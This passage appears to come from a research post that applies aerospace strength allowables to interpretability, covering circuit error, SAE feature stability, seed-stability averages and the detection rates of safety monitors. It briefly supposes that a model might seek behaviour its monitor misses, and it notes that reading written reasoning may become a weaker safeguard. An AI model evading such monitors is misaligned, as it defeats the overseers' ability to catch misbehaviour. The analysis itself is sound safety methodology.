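- Circuit error, or how often a circuit and the full model disagree. A researcher could draw 29 fresh sets of prompts, search for a circuit in each, and test all 29 circuits on the same separate prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 90% of future circuits would have an error no higher than the worst of the 29.
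- The error when researchers carry an ablation from one SAE to another, as Li measured for two image models.
- A monitor's detection rate, meaning the share of known cases of misbehaviour that it catches. Here the low tail is the dangerous one.

The data needed to bound circuit error are nearly available. Méloux and colleagues found circuits for 100 bootstrap datasets and reported the mean and variance of their errors. The fifth highest of those 100 errors would be a bound for 90% of circuits. This bound would be safer than one that assumes normally distributed errors, because the circuits sometimes fall into separate clusters. However, all the bootstrap datasets come from one original dataset, so the bound would cover variation from resampling but not from using a different team's prompts.

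Li's data are a clear example of the batch problem. Each setting has 2,560 matched pairs of features but only five SAEs, so each feature has four matches. With 95% confidence, the highest of a feature's four errors is an upper bound on its error for only 47% of future seeds. Sampling more features from the same SAEs wouldn't raise that share, but matching each feature against 29 other SAEs instead of four would raise it to 90%.

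Suppose a company trains ten monitors from different seeds and tests them on the same large set of cases. Their detection rates average 90%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the rates follow a normal distribution, the factors for ten specimens give a B-basis value of $90 - 2.35 \times 2$, or about 85%, and an A-basis value of $90 - 3.98 \times 2$, or about 82%. A company that trained one monitor and tested it on ten times as many cases would know that monitor's detection rate accurately but couldn't calculate either value.

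Even these bounds would apply only to cases like those in the test. A person trying to misuse a model, or the model itself, might look for behaviour that the monitor misses, whereas the load on a wing isn't deliberately aimed at its weakest part.

### Why pairwise overlaps do not fit the formula

The usual summary of stability is an average over pairs of runs. Barez and colleagues propose a standard version for features and circuits:

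$$\text{Seed-Stability} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \text{Align}(\mathcal{F}_i, \mathcal{F}_j).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_i$ is the set of features or circuits found with seed $i$, $K$ is the number of seeds, and Align is any similarity measure, such as the Jaccard index. This is a reasonable estimate of how similar two runs are on average. But pairs that share a run aren't independent, so an engineer can't treat the pairs as separate specimens.

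Suppose nine searches return eight identical circuits and one that shares nothing with them. Of the 36 pairs, 28 have a Jaccard index of 1 and eight have an index of 0. All eight zeros come from the one odd circuit, so they count as one failure rather than eight. The rule that the lowest of 29 results is a B-basis value requires independent results, so the 36 pairs don't satisfy it. Nine circuits can form only four pairs without using any circuit twice, and 29 such pairs would require 58 circuits.

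It takes less compute to fix one circuit as a reference and compare 29 new ones with it. The 29 overlaps are independent once the reference is fixed. If the lowest were 0.45, the researcher could say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of future circuits would have a Jaccard index of 0.45 or more with that reference. This is useful for checking whether others would confirm a published circuit. The tentative standard of Méloux and colleagues is instead an average index of at least 0.8, which a procedure could meet even if one search in ten returned an unrecognisable circuit.

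### Specifications, acceptance tests and loads

To use an allowable, engineers need a lower bound on strength, a specification for the material, a test for each new batch, and a load to compare with the strength. Interpretability has no agreed version of the last three.

A specification for an SAE would have to fix far more than its type and dictionary size. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues try to revive a feature once it hasn't fired for more than 20 consecutive training batches, but another team might choose a different limit or not revive features at all. SAE researchers who change how they treat dead features have no obligation to show that earlier results still hold, as a composite manufacturer would for its old allowable after changing its curing cycle.

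An acceptance test would be fairly easy to design. A group that had trained many SAEs to one specification could choose one as a reference and measure the share of its features that each of the others recovered. It could then reject any new SAE whose share fell more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. This would wrongly reject about 1% of good runs, provided the shares were normally distributed and the group had enough runs to estimate the average and standard deviation well. The test would catch a faulty training run, but it couldn't show that the reference itself was good.

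A harder problem is that interpretability lacks an equivalent of the load on a part. An airliner designer knows the greatest stress a part must bear, and so can tell whether an allowable of 82 is enough. Interpretability researchers have set many thresholds. Li allows an error of 0.25, and Asiaee certifies recovery above 0.90 or 0.95. But the researchers chose these thresholds themselves, and none is based on what a particular safety decision requires. If a safety argument needed a monitor to catch 80% of misbehaviour, the hypothetical monitors above would meet that requirement at both the A and B levels, but if it needed 84%, they would meet it only at the B level.

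As in the airliner rule, the level to demand depends on whether anything else would prevent an accident. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team does not yet consider its tools for translating internal activity into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That makes them like a structural member whose load others can take over, for which the B level can be acceptable. But an engineer who uses the lower standard must show that the remaining structure can carry the load. The same update warns that another safeguard, reading a model's written reasoning, may be getting weaker as models solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.
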